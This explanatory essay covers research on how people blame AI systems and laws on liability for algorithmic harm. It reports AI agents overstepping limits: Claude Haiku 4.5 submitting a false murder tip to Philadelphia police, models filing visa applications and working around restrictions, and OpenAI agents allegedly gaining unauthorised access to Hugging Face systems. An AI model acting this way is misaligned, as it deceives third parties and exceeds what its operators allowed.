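In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies of how people perceive AI systems, robots and drones. They found that human-like behaviour and some cultural contexts can lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. The machine's appearance, how researchers present it, the age of the person judging and the setting, such as a military or high-stakes one, may also matter. Overall, people seemed to attribute "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines.

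Few of these studies measured perceived moral agency directly, which is their main limitation. Jaime Banks published a scale for doing so in 2019. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), it covers a machine's morality and its dependence on programming or other human control. It measures what people attribute to the machine, whether or not they are right. Tok, Powell and Guellaï also had to rely on indirect signs such as blame, which are ambiguous. Someone who says a car was to blame for a crash may mean only that it caused the crash, as ice on the road might.

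In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people to rate 26 entities. Participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Of the AIs, they held a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software most morally responsible for harm, at about the same level as a chimpanzee. If Véliz is right that moral agents must be able to feel, many people may be wrong to hold machines even partly responsible.

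### Cars with two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. The car in their stories had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. The three studies had 786, 382 and 586 participants.

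In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver took over and hit a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who made the error, and they blamed a human (53 out of 100) about as much as a machine (50).

In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants in the first study rated the human's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's. Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the second study, a fully self-driving car scored 76 for blame, a machine driving under human supervision scored 60, and a machine supervising a human driver scored 49.

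Participants thought the humans and machines were equally competent, so perceived competence doesn't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

The scores combine blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's scores also combine ratings of the car and the company that made it. We therefore can't tell whether participants were excusing the car, the company or both. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with the same tendency would do too little to make manufacturers improve their cars.

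*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they held humans more responsible in the senses that concern present and future duties. People may therefore blame a machine for a bad decision without thinking it had the same duties as a human.

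*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment based on Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could actually punish someone. People who had delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated it to another person.

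### An AI agent that robs banks

Most of these experiments predate AI agents built on language models. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. The experiments varied who chose the goal, who chose the method and who did the hacking. The table gives average blame out of 100, from groups of roughly 50 to 80 people. The effect size is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

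| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI orders the hacking and a person does it | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asks for money and a person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

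When one party only asked for money and the other decided to steal it, participants put more blame on the one who decided to steal, whether human or AI. But they also judged humans more harshly for the same behaviour. A person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received a blame score of 87, while an AI that did so on a person's orders received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a person could have refused more easily. This fits the standard account, in which responsibility depends on freedom. But current language models often refuse such requests, so participants may have underestimated the AI's ability to refuse.

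In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of a safety test or failed to run one. Participants judged the developer harshly in both cases. Including the developer had little effect on how they judged the AI but made them judge the user less harshly. People can apparently hold a machine and its maker responsible at the same time, which should reassure those who fear that blaming machines will excuse the companies behind them.

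The fifth experiment is less reassuring. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for him dropped from 50 to 28, even though he had done nothing differently. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one without reducing another's blame.

These were all versions of one story, and the participants gave opinions rather than deciding a real case. Carro and Lagnado also assumed that whoever did the hacking intended it, which participants may have found less obvious when the hacker was an AI.

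### Blame that moves to someone else

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors who blame one have to put its share of the fault somewhere else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that share goes. They had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them the system couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

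Of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis, 69 (36%) had put some fault on the AI. One of them gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI's share removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. The company's share would have risen to 55% if it had taken over the AI's. Under many American rules, the victim's larger share would reduce their compensation.

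In 71 of the 97 answers that put fault on the AI, at least some of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user. Much of this may be arithmetic, since everyone else's share grows if a juror removes the AI and scales up the rest. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of the 95 answers they could test.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people who see minds in AI systems blame them more, and found at most a weak relationship (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). By contrast, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that perceiving a mind in an AI increased the blame people put on it. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used every day, not the ones in the cases.

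Nguyen and colleagues compare these shifts with what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the human operator closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel led operators to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operator of the Therac-25 in Tyler was misled in a similar way.

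Awad's findings fit this pattern, since participants blamed the human more than the machine when both drivers had failed. In Carro and Lagnado's study, however, participants blamed the AI more than its user when it chose to steal, even in a version where he had left it unsupervised. Perhaps people expect more of someone whose job is to watch a machine than of a customer who asks it for help. If so, a company could make its staff easier to blame just by calling them supervisors.

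### What blame can be evidence of

These experiments help predict what people will do. A company can learn from them that customers will blame its staff for software faults, and a court can learn that jurors may award a victim less money because they blame a machine. Researchers can also use them to test philosophers' claims about ordinary practice. Himma, for example, based his conditions for moral agency partly on how people blame and excuse one another. If about a third of mock jurors assign some fault to an AI system, ordinary practice may be less settled than philosophers who rely on it assume.

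*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) uses earlier experiments to argue that popular opinion is close to a functionalist view, on which some AI systems count as moral agents because treating them that way benefits the people they affect. But popular opinion could be wrong, as it was about the ladle. *Hiding Behind Machines* similarly notes about its own results that people can punish someone without moral justification.

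Some of the results suggest that people make mistakes by their own standards. In Carro and Lagnado's study, blame for a user fell by more than 20 points when his AI system was described as two components instead of one, although he had made the same request. Presumably few participants would say that this change in description makes him less blameworthy. But if responsibility were whatever people attributed, it would have made him less responsible.

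Different people read the two descriptions, so nobody had to reconcile the two ratings. Researchers could show both descriptions to the same people and ask whether they wanted to change either rating. If most then rated the user the same in both cases, we would have a reason to discount the original difference. We would still need an argument about what the user knew and could have prevented to decide which rating was right.

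## Who answers for algorithmic systems in law and practice

Someone who has lost money or been hurt because of a program needs to know whom to complain to, and can't wait for philosophers to agree on what a moral agent is. Helen Nissenbaum, who wanted everyone connected with a malfunction to answer for it, described in the 1990s four barriers that stop this from happening:

- *Many hands.* So many people work on a system that none of them seems to be the right one to ask.
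- *Bugs.* Developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software, so the harm they do looks like bad weather.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the computer as if it had acted by itself.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim an owner's rights over their programs, but make users accept terms that deny responsibility for any harm.

The excuse about bugs is partly true, since nobody can write a large program without errors. But a company that knows this can still test its program and warn its customers, and the inevitability of errors doesn't excuse it from doing either. The fourth barrier is stranger, because owners of other things often have to pay for the damage those things cause. A dog owner, for example, can't avoid liability for a bite by putting up a notice that disclaims responsibility.

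### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply within 90 days for the cheaper bereavement fare. The airline didn't give that discount after the journey, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer. When Moffatt applied, the airline refused. According to Business Law Today, the airline eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and told him it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

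Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and that he relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

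The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument, which the airline never properly explained, as a claim that its chatbot was a legal person. Retellings of the case often attribute that claim to the airline itself. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since a company is normally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. So even if Air Canada had proved that the chatbot was a moral agent, it would still have had to explain why it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said when it would have been liable for a clerk saying the same thing.

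The barrier of many hands didn't help the airline either. The tribunal seems to have had no evidence about who designed or programmed the chatbot, and Moffatt didn't need any. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without identifying anyone who had been careless. The tribunal traced responsibility only as far as the company, though some people insist that it must lead back to human beings.

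### Cars without a driver to fine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket, because tickets for moving violations went to drivers, so they reported the violation to the company.

This is a fairly narrow example of Moor's policy vacuums, because it doesn't extend to parking tickets, which go to the vehicle's owner. California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to deal with moving violations, but the relevant part took effect only in July 2026. Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice is mainly a report for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits that driverless fleets need.

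That arrangement suits a fleet better than a fine would. A ticket may make one driver more careful, but the company can correct every car at once because they all run the same software. The legislators only had to find someone who could change how the car drives, so they didn't have to decide whether it had broken the law in the way a person does.

In an earlier accident, the consequences for the company depended largely on what it told officials. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it thought the company had held back footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. According to the US Department of Justice, Cruise later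 admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for the report rather than for the car's actions.

### Claude's false police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes actions its language model Claude took on real websites during tests and internal use, including submitting a sensitive form when it should not have and working around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been set to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case when it had none.

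ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department about 20 visa applications that a model had submitted in May and August |
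| 9 October | Anthropic informs a White House task force and publishes its account |

The police therefore heard about the tip 81 days after it arrived, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those days, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay much more than faster reporting would have.

The tip had gone to spam and never reached a homicide investigator, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. A court that could only award compensation would have had almost nothing to award. But the police still had good reason to want to know what had happened, and Nissenbaum thought accountability should cover more than losses for reasons like this.

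Anthropic did answer to several parties. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, reports that police officials met the company's representatives. The public got a less detailed account because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police did not disclose which murder the tip concerned. The victim's family perhaps has the most reason to be upset, and if nobody has told them, they have had no answer.

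It is harder to say who was at fault. Anthropic, quoted by ABC News, explained that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote that list had clearly considered what could go wrong on a stranger's website, and forms seem an obvious addition. But most human testers would have known, without being told, not to submit a made-up tip about a murder. Such a tip is also arguably destructive, in which case the instructions did cover it and Claude failed to apply them.

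On either reading, the people who could have prevented the incident worked for Anthropic, since they decided to let the model act on real pages. It is fair to name Claude as the cause because it submitted the tip, and this becomes scapegoating only if people don't also ask who sent Claude to the site. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". This promise is realistic, but it also shows why the barrier of bugs persists. If some misbehaviour is always likely, the company needs to decide in advance how much is too much, and somebody outside the company should probably have a say.

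The White House task force told AI companies that disclosing and correcting such incidents was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not make clear what would happen to a company that refused. In September the heads of leading technology companies had signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". Companies that keep such promises may be accountable in practice, but victims can't enforce them in court.

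### What legislators have chosen

Legislators have tried several ways of deciding who pays:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution on robotics (2017) | Suggests making some robots "electronic persons" | Not binding, and never taken up in a legislative proposal |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 |
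| EU AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022) | Would have made it easier to prove that a careless party caused harm through AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California's Assembly Bill 316 (2025) | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws (2022 to 2024) | Exclude AI from legal personhood | In force |
| CLAIM Act | Would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Proposed in Congress |
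| SAFE AI Act | Would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft in Congress |

The European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was one of several options, and it concerned compensation for damage. It did not imply that robots could be guilty or deserve rights.

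In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the European Parliament's proposal to consider legal personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights, and the company model relies on human beings to represent and direct the company.

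The first complaint is less convincing now, but the point about companies is still a good one. An electronic person could pay for damage only if somebody gave it money or insurance, and a law could make whoever provided it liable instead. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind, and it stated in a later resolution that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

The Product Liability Directive instead treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the program was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Nissenbaum had recommended this kind of strict liability for consumer software. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which Matthias thought would leave nobody responsible. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume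 a defect if the company doesn't comply.

Under these rules, the tenant might have had a claim against the developer of the landlord's AI agent if the agent had injured her. She would not have needed to show what the developer could have foreseen about the agent's notes. The developer could still have argued that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

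The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither the captain of the women's chess club nor Moffatt could have used it. The captain would have to rely on discrimination law instead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells screening software, as an "agent" of the employers who used it. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to Workday rather than its software.

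The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depended on fault. For example, if someone had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims now depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

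California's Assembly Bill 316 stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the computer as a scapegoat in civil lawsuits. If the system allegedly harmed someone, they can't defend themselves by saying that it acted autonomously. But they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. In the tenant's case, a Californian landlord couldn't blame the agent. If he had tested it thoroughly and fitted an alarm, though, he could argue that no reasonable person would have expected what happened, and he might win. The responsibility gap therefore remains where every human involved took proper care.

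Idaho passed a law in 2022 excluding AI from legal personhood, and North Dakota and Utah did the same in the next two years. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property. That declaration wouldn't settle whether AI systems are sentient, because sentience, unlike the right to own property, isn't something legislators can decide.

In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) reported that the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its rule on unintended actions would fit the Claude incidents closely, since the Philadelphia police were a third party with no contract with Anthropic. Courts may face similar questions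 sooner. ABC News reports a lawsuit against OpenAI after its agents allegedly gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test.

### Liability without moral agency

None of the measures in force requires a judge to decide whether a machine is a moral agent. To apply the Product Liability Directive, a court must identify a manufacturer, a defect and an injury. Under California's law, the defence that a machine acted autonomously fails even if the autonomy is real, so a court could reach the same result whether it agreed with Johnson or with Floridi.

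Even granting a machine legal personhood would not settle whether it is a moral agent. American maritime law has long let people sue ships, which nobody considers moral agents. American law also once denied enslaved people most of the rights of legal persons, although they were moral agents. List's proposal is unusual in letting a machine's fitness to be held responsible affect where it may operate. A regulator who adopted it would have to investigate questions about machines' moral agency that current law avoids.

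This is a practical advantage, because judges aren't well placed to choose between theories of intention, and victims shouldn't have to wait while they try. It also means that we learn little about moral agency from who pays. Air Canada lost because it was careless and the chatbot was on its website, and a far more capable chatbot in the same place would presumably have led to the same result.

### What compensation leaves out

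A victim may receive a payment without learning who was to blame. Negligence law compares what a defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, and a company can fall short of this standard even if none of its staff did anything very bad.

Criminal courts look for guilty individuals, but they don't always find the right ones. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but prosecuting only the person nearest the machine looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone.

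An Italian court, by contrast, convicted three Google executives over a video of students assaulting a disabled person. The company had removed the video two months after the students uploaded it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics objected that a platform could not realistically approve every upload, and an appeal court later acquitted the executives.

Compensation also doesn't guarantee an explanation, since a company can settle a claim without saying what went wrong. Explanations can be even harder to get when the software is proprietary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided they received written warnings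 about the software's limits. The defendant, Eric Loomis, could check whether some of the information about him was correct, but not how the program weighed it. The European rules on disclosing evidence should help in some cases, but only for people who sue and can already make their claim plausible.

A court can order a company to pay, but it can't make anyone there sorry. The law can make an apology less risky, and since 2006 an apology in British Columbia has not counted as an admission of fault or liability. Air Canada could therefore have apologised to Moffatt without weakening its case. By the tribunal's reasoning, an apology from the chatbot would have been the airline's own, because the chatbot was part of its website. But Moffatt might reasonably have wanted someone at Air Canada to know that the airline had apologised.
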